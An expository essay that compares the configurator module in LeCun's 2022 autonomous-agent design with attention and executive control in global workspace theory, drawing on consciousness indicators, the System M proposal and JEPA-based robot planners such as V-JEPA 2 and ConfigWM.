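# The configurator in LeCun's AI architecture, compared with attention and executive control in global workspace theory

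## LeCun's agent architecture and global workspace theory

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for a machine that learns how the world works and plans its own actions. The design has six modules, one of which, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when attention selects it into the global workspace, a small shared store whose contents all of those systems can use. The configurator and the attention in Baars's theory both focus a set of specialised components on one matter at a time, so they could be taken for the same mechanism, but few authors have compared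 them directly.

### Six modules and a search for the cheapest future

LeCun calls his text a position paper and claims no priority for its ideas, writing that other authors had already formulated almost all of them. He offers a way to fit them together. Perception takes signals from sensors and estimates the current state of the world. The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts future states from the current state and the actions under consideration. The cost module reduces any state, actual or predicted, to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". Part of that number comes from an intrinsic cost, which represents things such as pain and hunger and which training does not change. The rest comes from a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states with their costs.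 The actor generates sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.

The configurator takes input from the other five modules. Given a task, it prepares perception, the world model, the cost and the actor by modulating their parameters and attention circuits. LeCun describes its role as "executive control". *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, describes it more simply as the part that lets the system switch between tasks. The need for a configurator follows from LeCun's hypothesis that humans and animals have a single world-model engine, which the brain reconfigures for each situation, rather than a separate model for each. His agent also has only one engine, so it can work on only one complex task at a time.

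The configurator sends out settings, which are signals that change how a module works, such as a weight, a gate or an extra input token. The perception module passes contents to the world model, which passes contents to the cost module. Contents are representations of something, such as a seen object or a predicted state, that the receiving module can use.

Planning in this design is a search. Write s[0] for the state that perception estimates, and a[0], a[1] and so on for the actions in a candidate sequence. The world model predicts each state from the one before it,

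s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]),

and the cost module adds up the energy of the predicted states,

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The actor then revises the sequence to lower F, and the loop repeats until F stops falling. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can compute how a small change in each action would change F, and use that gradient to reduce it. Where the possible actions are few and discrete, it can use dynamic programming or tree search instead. Once it has a sequence with a low F, it carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and repeats the whole process. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's agent differs in that it learns its world model and much of its cost function.

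Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver who slows down before an intersection in case another car ignores the stop sign. A world model that can represent several plausible futures will include a collision, and braking is the action sequence that keeps the expected discomfort low. For routine behaviour, the agent can skip the search for an action sequence and use a trained policy that maps the perceived state directly to an action. LeCun later used the term "objective-driven AI" for agents that choose actions by minimising a cost over predicted futures. In 2022 the design was a proposal, and Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

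### Competition and broadcast

Baars wanted to explain why the stream of consciousness is narrow and serial when the nervous system has an enormous capacity and does most of its work unconsciously and in parallel. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* traces his answer to early artificial intelligence. Groups under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed architectures in which large collections of specialised programs solved problems together through a short-lived common memory, and the term "global workspace" comes from that work. In Baars's theory, specialised brain systems, usually called modules, take the place of the programs, and each has its own narrow job.

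Because the workspace holds very little, the modules' representations compete to enter it. A representation may gain strength because its stimulus is strong, or because attention amplifies it as relevant to what the person is doing. The winner enters the workspace and is broadcast, which means it can influence processing in every module, including those that had no part in producing it. According to the theory, broadcast explains why a person can talk about, remember, reason from and act on something they consciously see, while something processed unconsciously has only local effects. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* summarises Baars's view that conscious experience is unified, sequential and limited to a few items at any moment, features explained by the workspace's small capacity.

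Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later turned this into a theory about neurons. Their workspace is a network of cells with long-range connections, spread densely over prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, a first wave of activity runs forward from the senses to higher areas, and signals then return to the sensory areas and strengthen whichever representations fit current goals. If the activity crosses a threshold, it "ignites", meaning it sustains itself across the network while inhibition suppresses competitors, so that two contents do not ignite at once. Dehaene, quoted in *Apophatic science*, defines the conscious as "whichever representation, at a given time, wins the competition" for the workspace and so becomes available for sharing and decision-making across the system.

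*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in support of global workspace theory, including one in which Van Vugt and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to move their eyes to one place if they saw a faint stimulus and to another if they did not. Activity in early visual areas followed the stimulus, whatever the monkey did. Late activity in prefrontal cortex followed the monkey's answer, even when the monkey reported a stimulus that wasn't there. Signals from unseen stimuli tended to die out before reaching prefrontal cortex. This is good evidence that a late event, far from the sensory areas, accompanies reported seeing, but weaker evidence that the event is a broadcast. *The global neuronal workspace as a broadcasting network* makes the general point that the usual neural signatures show efficient communication between distant regions,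 but that processes other than broadcasting would leave much the same traces.

### Attention, executive control and two senses of "conscious"

Selection for the workspace is bottom-up when the strength of the input decides the competition, as when a loud bang interrupts a conversation. It is top-down when goals and the current state decide it, as when someone scans a crowd for a friend's face. The theory needs both, although its proponents do not always weight them equally. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* reproduces a summary by Dehaene and Naccache in which top-down amplification lifts a representation into a brain-wide state and so makes it conscious.

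Executive control is broader than attention. It sets and switches goals and rules, as well as directing top-down attention, so that other processes serve the current task. A system can exercise this control without holding any of the contents it directs, as in the neural network that Gisiger and Kerszberg (2006) built in *A Model for Integrating Elementary Neural Functions into Delayed-Response Behavior*. Some parts of the network hold activity about the stimulus: a visual representation, a working memory and a plan. A separate group of executive units, whose activity reflects the task, manages the flow of information between those parts without holding the stimulus information itself. When the executive units are in one pattern, the network retains an image through a delay. When they are in another, it recalls a different image that training has paired with the first.

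Control and workspace are different functions, however, and one part of a model may perform both. Dehaene's group modelled the Stroop task, in which colour words and colours compete to determine a response, using a workspace that also does some of the controlling. According to *Apophatic science*, this workspace combines signals about vigilance and reward with incoming stimuli, and the network learns from that combination to answer correctly despite the interference, without an explicit rule.

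The word "conscious" also has two senses that need to be distinguished. Butlin and colleagues adopt the philosopher Ned Block's definition of access consciousness, in which a state is access conscious when its subject can draw on it freely in reasoning and use it directly to guide rational action, including spoken reports. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, which Thomas Nagel described as there being "something it is like" to have it. The two usually occur together, since people can usually report what they experience, but the concepts are distinct, and it is an open question whether one can occur without the other. Some researchers hold that people experience more than they can access, with attention selecting only part of their experience for report.

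Global workspace theory is primarily a theory of access. (Dehaene and colleagues call this global availability C1, and reserve C2 for self-monitoring.) Extending the theory to experience requires a further claim. Dehaene and Naccache explicitly postulate that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Butlin and colleagues also read the theory as one of phenomenal consciousness, because experience is their subject. Someone who accepts the account of access but rejects the postulate can agree with nearly everything the theory implies about how a machine works without drawing any conclusion about whether the machine feels anything.

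### Four conditions for a workspace

Comparing global workspace theory with an engineering design requires a version of the theory that engineers can check. Butlin and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, supplied one by deriving a set of "indicators" from each of several theories. An indicator is a property that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness if that theory were right. They used the method again in a later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025). Global workspace theory yields four indicators, each building on the one before.

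The system must first have several specialised modules that can work in parallel. They need not be isolated from one another, and their functions may emerge in training. Second, it must have a workspace with less capacity than the modules that feed it have combined. This bottleneck requires a selective attention mechanism to determine what enters the workspace. The third condition is global broadcast, which means that every module must be able to take in what the workspace holds. Information therefore has to flow back even to the modules that process the senses, whereas a system could meet the first two conditions with information flowing only from input modules through the bottleneck to an output.

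The wording of the fourth condition matters most for the configurator. It requires "state-dependent attention", which should give the system "the capacity to use the workspace to query modules in succession" in order "to perform complex tasks". State-dependent attention means that selection into the workspace must respond to the system's present state as well as to new input, so that there is top-down as well as bottom-up attention. Butlin and colleagues say that representations "in the workspace itself or in other modules" may affect what the workspace takes from each module. This wording allows a module outside the workspace to steer selection, but doesn't require that such a module exist.

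They also sketch how one might build the mechanism, using the key-query attention that is standard in current AI. At each moment the workspace computes a query q from its own state, and each module i offers a key kᵢ, which indicates what it has available, and a value vᵢ, which is the information itself. The weight on module i is the similarity of its key to the query, divided by the sum of the similarities for all modules:

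wᵢ = sim(q, kᵢ) / Σⱼ sim(q, kⱼ).

The workspace then receives the weighted sum of the values. Since the weights add up to one, a module can gain influence only if others lose it, which creates the competition that the theory requires. A different state gives a different query q, which produces a different selection from the same module outputs. This mechanism only loosely resembles the brain, because key-query attention assigns graded weights and has no equivalent of the all-or-nothing step of ignition.

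State-dependence is easy to achieve in a system with broadcast, which already carries information from the workspace back to the modules. Using it to run a long task is harder, and Butlin and colleagues consider training a system to do so a serious unsolved problem. A real system can also have state-dependent attention, the first half of the condition, without broadcast. Their example is Perceiver, a 2021 neural network that passes large inputs through a small internal space. They credit it with state-dependent attention because what it takes in next depends on what it has already processed. But its number of layers limits how many inputs it can take in sequence, it has to start afresh with each new task, and its input modules do not generally receive information back from the internal space.

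Butlin and colleagues use planning a dinner party to illustrate how a workspace can query modules in succession. The planner looks in the fridge, searches memory, imagines how a dish would taste, how hard it would be to cook and how the guests would get on, then weighs the results and decides. Suppose the fridge contains aubergines. With the goal and the aubergines both in the workspace, it is useful to query memory next about whether any of the guests has ever refused them. If one has, the next query goes to imagination, about a different dish. Each query depends on the previous answer, and no module could have produced the whole series alone. The workspace maintains the goal throughout, along with compressed summaries of interim conclusions, and passes queries and responses between modules. Bottom-up attention alone could not do this, because it would select whatever input was strongest,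 even if that input was irrelevant to the goal.

LeCun's configurator clearly changes how the other modules operate to suit the task, but it is much less clear whether it ever selects a content and makes it available to every module. A controller that issues settings but never selects contents may fall short of what the theory means by attention. Butlin and colleagues mention the configurator once, as an example of AI research that borrows features associated with consciousness, but do not test it against their four conditions. Even if the configurator met the condition of state-dependent attention, that alone would not show that a machine of LeCun's design was conscious, because the theory takes only the four conditions together to be sufficient. The theory also has serious rivals, including higher-order theories, on which a representation can be in the workspace and remain unconscious.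 Applying the theory to machines also assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in any material, which Butlin and colleagues adopt only as a working hypothesis. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of that group, writes in *AI and Consciousness* that AI architectures are beginning in some respects to resemble those that consciousness scientists associate with conscious systems, and that experts still do not know what to conclude. The 2023 report originally stated that there were "no obvious barriers to building conscious AI systems". In a later version, Butlin and Long limited the statement to systems that satisfy the indicators, and added that such a system would not definitely be conscious.

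## How the configurator works and what its design leaves open

LeCun's section on the configurator fills less than two of his proposal's sixty-odd pages. He describes more of its role in scattered remarks about the cost module, the world model and the actor. He assigns the configurator many tasks but proposes no mechanism for the hardest part of its job.

### What the configurator reads and changes

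LeCun omits the configurator's inputs from the other modules in his diagram for clarity, and he doesn't specify what they carry. Perception might send its whole estimate of the state of the world, or only a few numbers that summarise it. He writes more about the configurator's outputs, which can route signals, switch on sub-networks, and adjust parameters and attention.

The best place for the configurator to adjust perception depends on the task. LeCun compares this adjustment to the way people prime themselves to spot an item in a cluttered drawer or fruit in a forest. When a task needs rapid detection of a simple pattern, the configurator could change weights in the low layers of a convolutional network, which respond to small local features. Fastening two parts together with screws requires seeing how the parts are positioned relative to each other, and local features carry little of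 that information. For such tasks, the configurator would adjust the high layers, where LeCun imagines transformer blocks.

A transformer block processes a set of tokens, vectors that might each represent one object, and each token draws information from the others through attention. The configurator can change what the block computes by adding an extra token, while the block's weights stay the same. In the first layer, the extra token receives a share of every other token's attention and passes some of its information to them. The other tokens then enter the next layer with different queries and keys, so they attend to one another differently. LeCun considers this a convenient way to get many different functions out of one network.

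Extra tokens can also configure the world model when it predicts far ahead, because long-range prediction is mostly about objects and how they interact. A transformer treats its tokens as an unordered set, so it doesn't matter which object occupies which slot. When the model predicts only the next moment of a video, most of the image shifts slightly, so the predictor can make much of the prediction by moving each local feature vector to a neighbouring position. The configurator then opens and closes the gates that determine which vector goes where.

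The configurator may also influence which futures the agent predicts. LeCun's world model has latent variables, which are extra inputs representing what the present state doesn't determine, such as whether an approaching car will stop. During planning, the agent samples these variables from a probability distribution, and each sample produces a different predicted future. LeCun lists the configurator as one possible source of the distribution. If it is the source, it could make predicted collisions frequent or rare, which would affect the agent's caution as much as changing its costs would.

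Finally, the configurator adjusts the policy that the actor uses for routine behaviour. The agent can plan with its world model, then train the policy to produce the same actions from the same states, until the agent can act without planning.

### Two reasons for having one, and a price

LeCun gives two reasons for using a single, configurable world model. The first is hardware reuse, since a single circuit can serve all the agent's tasks if memory for parameters is scarce and the tasks can be done one after another. The second is knowledge sharing. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that a model trained on an environment needs only minor changes to serve many tasks there, so the configurator could modulate a small portion of the parameters and leave the rest unchanged. A robot could then use what it learned about friction from opening drawers when it tightens a screw. The agent might also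 reason by analogy, applying the model as configured for one situation to another.

LeCun speculates that a brain large enough to hold many independent world models might not need a configurator. Enough hardware would remove the hardware reason for having one, but the shared-knowledge reason would remain, because each independent model would have to learn about friction separately. That reason depends on how much different tasks have in common, an empirical question that the 2022 proposal does not test.

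LeCun's agent can handle only one complex task at a time, because a world model configured for finding a screw cannot also be used to work out a route across the room. But the agent can run several policies at once, each specialised for its own set of tasks. It could therefore walk by habit while planning a repair, but it could not plan two repairs at once.

### Setting subgoals through the cost

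LeCun suggests that the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals, which it does by adjusting the cost module. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

Each ICᵢ(s) is the energy that one intrinsic cost assigns to the state, for instance because the battery is low. Each TCⱼ(s) is the energy that one part of the critic assigns to it (TC is short for "trainable cost"). The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

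Suppose a robot has to join two parts and is missing a screw. It is considering two plans, and for simplicity each plan leads to a single predicted state. Plan A is to search the drawer. A critic trained for the subgoal "find the screw" gives the outcome 0.2, a low energy because the robot will probably have the screw, and the battery cost gives it 0.3. Plan B is to recharge, which scores 0.9 on the critic and 0.1 on the battery cost. With a weight of 1 on the critic and 0.5 on the battery, the totals are

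A: 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35
B: 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

and the robot searches the drawer. If the configurator changes the weights to 0.1 and 1, they become

A: 0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.32
B: 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.19

and the robot recharges. The predicted outcomes and their four scores are the same in both cases. Only the ratio of the weights matters to the choice, and the robot changes its mind when the battery weight reaches three and a half times the critic weight. Once it has the screw, the configurator can lower the weight on "find the screw" and raise the weight on a critic for the next subgoal.

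A weighted sum of this kind is limited to critics that the agent already has. LeCun therefore considers a more flexible critic, a transformer that measures how far the world is from a stated condition, such as the nut being on the screw. The configurator would specify the condition with extra tokens, so one network could score states against many subgoals, perhaps including some that were not in its training.

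LeCun does not want the same flexibility for the intrinsic cost, which contains the agent's basic drives. He thinks it must be immutable to prevent the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting towards something bad. It may also contain safety guardrails, such as a high energy for wielding dangerous tools. If the configurator could modulate the intrinsic cost in complex ways, these drives and guardrails might become difficult to control. If it can change only the weights, an engineer can inspect them to see how much each drive counts at any moment.

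However, simple modulation alone does not make a guardrail safe. In the equation, a weight of zero removes a cost entirely, and a large enough weight on a critic can outweigh any intrinsic cost whose energy is finite. In the example, increasing the weight on finding the screw eventually stops the battery from influencing the robot. To keep a guardrail effective, a designer would need a minimum for its weight and a maximum for the critic weights, and the equation has neither.

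### What LeCun leaves open

LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" of the least understood parts of his proposal. It is supposed to identify a series of subgoals for a complex task and configure the agent to achieve them one by one, but he does not specify how. In the example above, it is easy to see how a change of weights sends the robot to the drawer. It is harder to see how the agent first works out that joining two parts requires a screw, and that it should therefore find one next. LeCun leaves the question of how a configurator could learn to do this for future investigation.

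LeCun's account of hierarchical planning partly explains where subgoals come from. A high-level world model predicts in large steps and abstract terms, while a low-level one predicts in small steps and detail. The actor first searches for a short sequence of abstract "actions" that would make the high-level cost low. Each abstract action is a condition that the low-level state must satisfy by a certain time for the high-level prediction to come true. The low-level planner treats these conditions as subgoals, each with a cost that measures how far it is from being met, and searches for movements that meet them. The subgoals therefore come from the actor's search, and LeCun adds only that the configurator "may" configure the cost modules involved. He does not explain how this search relates to the configurator's own job of finding subgoals. The configurator might have little to find if hierarchical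 planning worked, but LeCun describes hierarchical planning as largely unsolved.

LeCun also leaves the module's internal structure open. He describes the forms its outputs might take, such as weights, gates and tokens, but not the network that would produce them or the memory it would need to track its progress through a long task. He briefly suggests that the configurator's work may resemble the self-monitoring that Dehaene and colleagues call C2. He assumes that all the modules are differentiable, so engineers could in principle train the configurator by gradient descent along with the rest, but he proposes no training objective for it. He also doesn't settle where tasks come from. The configurator acts "given a task to be executed", which might come from a person or from the agent's own drives.

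### System M, a controller for learning

LeCun returned to the problem of control in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), written with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. They argue that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment because people manage the learning. Engineers choose the data, decide which kind of training comes first and judge when to stop. A large language model, for example, goes through a long phase of predicting text and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Children, by contrast, switch between watching, trying things out and listening to instructions without anyone arranging the sequence.

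Their proposal divides an agent into three systems. System A learns from observation and includes the world model. System B learns from action. System M, the meta-controller, determines when each of them learns, from what data, and how they connect. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control plane of a computer network, which sets the paths data takes but does not carry the data. System M likewise monitors low-dimensional signals but does not process raw sensory input or motor commands. They distinguish three types of signal. Epistemic signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and novelty, describe the state of the other systems. Somatic signals, such as pain and energy level, come from the body. Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important things in the environment, such as a direct gaze or a looming object.

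In response, System M opens and closes the pathways between Systems A and B, the sensors, the motors and an episodic memory, which stores past experience. It can also switch a system from learning to inference, where the system uses what it knows without changing, and give it a target or an internal reward. In one of the more elaborate routines, learning from imagination, System M puts Systems A and B into inference mode and feeds them from memory instead of the senses. It sends their actions to an internal simulation instead of the motors, then triggers learning on the imagined sequences that succeeded. Dupoux and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in sleep, when the brain shuts off most sensory input and movement but replays recent experience.

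System M is a policy π(aᵐ | sᵐ) that maps an internal state sᵐ, made up of these signals, to an action aᵐ on the pathways. The policy is hardwired as a fixed table that determines when the agent explores, plans or acts. Dupoux and colleagues concede that this may seem extreme, since people acquire new learning strategies at school, but argue that a fixed controller can support learning from a teacher. It only has to recognise cues such as pointing or direct gaze and route what the teacher is highlighting to the systems that learn.

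The table would come from simulated evolution. A set of parameters φ, which acts as a genome, specifies System M and the starting condition of Systems A and B. An agent with that genome lives a whole simulated life, during which A and B learn and M stays the same. A fitness function then scores the life, and an outer optimisation loop adjusts φ. This would take a very large amount of computation, because each life provides only one data point and the outer loop would need millions of them.

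Dupoux and colleagues cite the configurator, alongside architectures based on global workspace theory, as earlier work on specifying tasks flexibly. They do not present System M as a new version of the configurator, so the following comparison is a reconstruction from the two texts.

| | Configurator (2022) | System M (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | All other modules, in an unspecified form | Low-dimensional signals, such as prediction error and energy level |
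| Changes | Weights, gates and tokens inside perception, the world model, the cost and the actor | Pathways between systems, and whether each system is learning or in use |
| Effect on goals | Sets subgoals by configuring the cost | Can provide targets and internal rewards |
| Main purpose | To fit one world model to the current task | To manage learning and switch between modes of operation |
| Source of its rules | Left open | Simulated evolution, then fixed for life |

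The two controllers overlap where System M provides a target or a reward, which is close to what the configurator does with the cost. Otherwise they work at different levels, and one agent could have both. When prediction errors rose, System M could switch the agent from habit to planning, and a configurator could then prepare the world model for the specific task. System M also comes with an account of how a controller gets its rules, which LeCun left open in 2022, although this mostly moves the difficulty into the outer loop. It helps less with subgoals, because a fixed table that responds to prediction error and battery level can determine that it is time to plan but has no obvious way of arriving at "find the screw". A further question is what a controller can infer about the world from such summary signals alone.

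Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint that needs substantial work before anyone can build it, and they think fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away. But they cite working systems that contain parts of System M, including one that decides for each problem whether to search through imagined futures or react quickly.

### Built systems and where their goals come from

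Researchers have made more progress on the world model than on the configurator. Much of this work uses the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the type of world model LeCun recommends. A JEPA converts what it observes into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation rather than the next image, so it can ignore unpredictable details.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used one to control robot arms. They first trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images. They then froze it and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, so that the system could anticipate the effects of the arm's movements. To plan, the system searches for the actions that minimise

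E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z represents the current camera image, s is the position of the arm and gripper, and P is the representation that the predictor expects after the actions a₁ to a_T. The goal z_g is the representation of an image that shows the desired result, and E is the sum of the absolute differences between prediction and goal. The robot then acts and replans as in LeCun's planning loop.

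The experimenters supplied the goal images. A single movement needed one image, but picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took three, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system planned towards the first image for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. With these subgoals it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box, in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations and also worked from goal images, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. The results are good evidence that a learned world model can guide a real arm, but no evidence that the system can divide up a task, because people chose the subgoals and a step count determined when to move on.

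Assran and colleagues explain that without the extra images, the system would have to plan much further ahead. Small errors in each prediction would accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences would grow exponentially. Dividing a task into subgoals avoids both problems, which is why LeCun wants a module that does it. The system also lacks the configurator's other functions. The encoder produces the same representation of a scene whatever the goal is, and the predictor doesn't receive the goal. Only the target in the cost function changes from one task to the next.

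Later planners of this kind get their goals in much the same way. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the standard method as minimising the distance between predicted and goal representations, and calls the performance of recent examples "promising yet still limited". *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) replaces the goal image with a written instruction, a more natural way to give a robot a task. A frozen language model encodes the instruction and feeds the result directly to both the predictor and the module that generates actions. The instruction therefore influences prediction and action, as a configurator's settings would, but no module decides which settings the task requires. The visual encoder is frozen here too. For the real-robot experiments, the researchers trained a separate model for each of two tasks, whereas LeCun introduced the configurator so that one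 model could serve many tasks.

ConfigWM, a system from October 2026, comes closer to LeCun's idea. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the configurator as their model and build one of its functions, the priming of perception. They wanted a planner that could ignore irrelevant movement, so they took three simulated tasks (moving through two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm) and added up to eight moving lookalikes of the target to the images. A written query specifies which object matters, for instance by its colour. The encoder receives the query and the image, and learns to output the representation of the same scene without the lookalikes. A predictor learns how these representations change with the robot's actions, and the planner searches for actions that bring them close to the representation of a goal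 image.

The query works as a setting because the system represents the same image differently under different queries. To check this, Shen and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the representations back into images without access to the query. When they changed only the colour in the query, the decoded image showed a different block, while the goal position remained and the other blocks largely disappeared. In planning tests with the correct query, the system succeeded in 67.8 per cent of attempts on average across the cluttered versions of the tasks. With a query about another object in the scene, it succeeded in 31.6 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent for random actions. The drop is expected because the wrong query also changes how the system represents the goal image, so the planner measures its progress by the wrong object. Still, it shows that a single setting on perception can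 determine whether a world model is of any use for a task.

The setting also helps the planner cope with clutter. With eight lookalikes in view, ConfigWM kept an average of 83.8 per cent of its clean-scene success rate, while the systems without a query kept 42 per cent. Training those systems on cluttered images did not reliably help, presumably because nothing in the images indicates which of several similar moving objects matters.

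However, ConfigWM has no module that could write the query. The experimenters provide both the query and the goal image, and the query stays the same while the robot works. The query configures only perception, while the predictor and the cost receive no settings of their own and operate on what perception passes to them. Shen and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each of the three environments, even when they used one encoder for all of them. Within an environment, the tasks differ mainly in which object is the target, so the results are weak evidence for LeCun's larger hypothesis that one world model with small adjustments could serve very different tasks.

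None of these systems has a configurator in LeCun's sense. In each, people provide the goal and, where a task has stages, the stages too. If anyone is building a configurator, it is most likely LeCun's own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to develop world models at AMI Labs. NeuronFeed's company profile, *ami labs*, describes systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". This matches the 2022 design, but the profile doesn't mention a configurator. It lists Pascale Fung, who worked on ConfigWM, as chief research and innovation officer, so the idea is at least familiar there.

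AMI Labs has revealed little else. In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that LeCun has indicated there may be no product for about five years.

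## The view that the configurator does the work of workspace attention

On this view, LeCun's configurator and the attention of global workspace theory are one mechanism under two names. The view is a reconstruction, since neither LeCun nor the workspace researchers whose statements support the match equate the two. The argument is that state-dependent attention is whatever lets a system's goals and present state determine what its modules contribute, in an order that serves a complex task. The configurator does this for LeCun's agent, so it does the work of state-dependent attention. Whether the configurator does all this depends on what LeCun wrote about it. The definition of attention could also be criticized for leaving out the workspace.

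### Statements that support the match

LeCun comes close to this view when he compares his modules with parts of the brain. He suggests that the configurator may correspond to prefrontal structures that "perform executive control and modulate attention", and Dehaene's workspace network is dense in the same region. But the shared location is weak evidence for the view, because LeCun places the world model and the critic in the prefrontal cortex too, and he calls the comparison with the brain somewhat speculative.

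LeCun's account of how the configurator affects perception is better evidence. He writes that only a small part of the perceived state of the world is relevant to any given task, and that the configurator primes perception to extract that part. In a statement in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*, he adds that perception is to "discard the rest". Most people would call this selective attention.

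LeCun also speculates that what he calls the illusion of consciousness may be a side effect of a configurator-like module in the brain. The single world model that he attributes to people would also explain why they can consciously reason about only one task at a time. Baars explained a similar limit by the small capacity of the workspace, but his limit is on how many contents can be conscious at once rather than on how many tasks a person can reason about. These limits differ because a single task, such as building a table, brings many contents to mind one after another.

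Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, mention the configurator and global workspace architectures in consecutive sentences, as two attempts at flexibility. LeCun evidently accepts that both address the same problem. They could still solve it in different ways, so arguing that the configurator matches workspace attention requires a detailed account of how workspace attention would operate.

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) describes a design that links separately trained networks, such as those for vision, language and movement, through a shared space that translates between their formats. A dedicated attention system determines which networks are connected to that space. The workspace can hold a representation of the current task, which produces a query, and each network has a key. If a network's key matches the query, the workspace copies that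 network's content and translates it into the formats of all the others. An exceptionally strong or surprising input has a "master key" that admits it to the workspace whatever the query is.

The closest parallel to LeCun's configurator is that VanRullen and Kanai let the task instructions set which modules are connected before any input arrives. If vision is connected and recognises a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to flee both arise in the workspace, but the system flees only if its movement module is also connected. Attention in this design therefore determines both which contents enter the workspace and which modules act on them, so the system's response to the same tiger depends on the task. LeCun's configurator likewise prepares the modules for a task in advance, and the agent's response to what it then sees depends on that preparation.

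In *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l'Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*, a later account of the same research programme, VanRullen writes that the attention system takes into account the system's state, its goals and each module's current content when it admits a module. The configurator has a task and receives input from every module, so it could in principle use all three.

LeCun compares the configurator's work with C2, self-monitoring, rather than C1, global availability, and this counts against matching it with workspace attention. VanRullen and Kanai say that their own design may lack self-monitoring, so if LeCun's comparison is right, the configurator would supply something missing from their workspace rather than duplicate its attention. A defender of the match can answer that the configurator contributes to both C1 and C2, because LeCun describes C1 as "largely related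 with the modulation of attention", and modulating attention is part of the configurator's job. But this answer relies on LeCun's description of C1, which mentions attention but omits what Dehaene and colleagues mean by C1, the availability of information throughout the system.

### The fourth condition, clause by clause

The fourth condition that Butlin and colleagues derive from global workspace theory is state-dependent attention that can query modules in succession. This condition combines several requirements, and LeCun's description meets some of them better than others.

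Selection must depend on the state of the system as well as on new input. As LeCun describes it, the configurator meets the first condition, because it takes input from all the other modules and configures them for the situation at hand. It is less clear whether new input unrelated to the task can redirect it. Suppose the configurator has primed a robot's perception to look for screws, and a fire starts nearby. If perception discards the smoke as irrelevant, the smoke never becomes part of the estimated state of the world. The intrinsic cost, which should respond to danger, is computed from that estimate, so it does not rise, and nothing prompts the configurator to change its settings. A designer could exempt danger signals from priming, which would serve the same purpose as VanRullen and Kanai's master key, but LeCun describes no such exemption. He does say that animals pay special attention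 to ambiguous percepts because these may signal danger, but he attributes this to common sense and gives the configurator no role in it.

Attention must also influence what the workspace takes up from each module. Priming perception for screws influences what perception passes on, and LeCun extends the idea to the world model, which simulates only the aspects of the world that matter to the task. On theories of attention as biased competition, in which goals favor some competing representations over others, priming would itself count as selection. LeCun's text meets the requirement if "takes up" covers anything that one module passes to another, but not, as it stands, if the phrase means admission to a shared workspace, because he doesn't call anything in the design a workspace.

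In VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, attention connects whole modules to the workspace, but modules may also have their own attention systems, such as one that highlights a single object in a scene. They recommend that all these systems interact, for instance by sharing queries. The configurator's priming of perception for screws resembles the attention inside a module. LeCun also says that the configurator can route signals and activate sub-networks, which sounds more like connecting modules, but most of his examples are changes within a single module.

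The cost module offers a more formal parallel. LeCun's cost is a weighted sum, like the workspace input that Butlin and colleagues sketch, and its drives and critics compete for influence through the weights that the configurator sets. But this competition produces a single number that measures how bad a state is, not a representation of a screw or a tiger that other modules could use.

The configurator least resembles workspace attention when it comes to calling modules in succession. LeCun expects it to find a sequence of subgoals and set the agent up for each in turn, so the steps are subgoals rather than queries to modules. When the agent plans for a subgoal, its modules work in a fixed order, whereas in the dinner-party example each answer determines which module to query next. VanRullen and Kanai describe this kind of thinking as slow because it requires repeated calls to top-down attention,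 which recruits the relevant modules "one function at a time".

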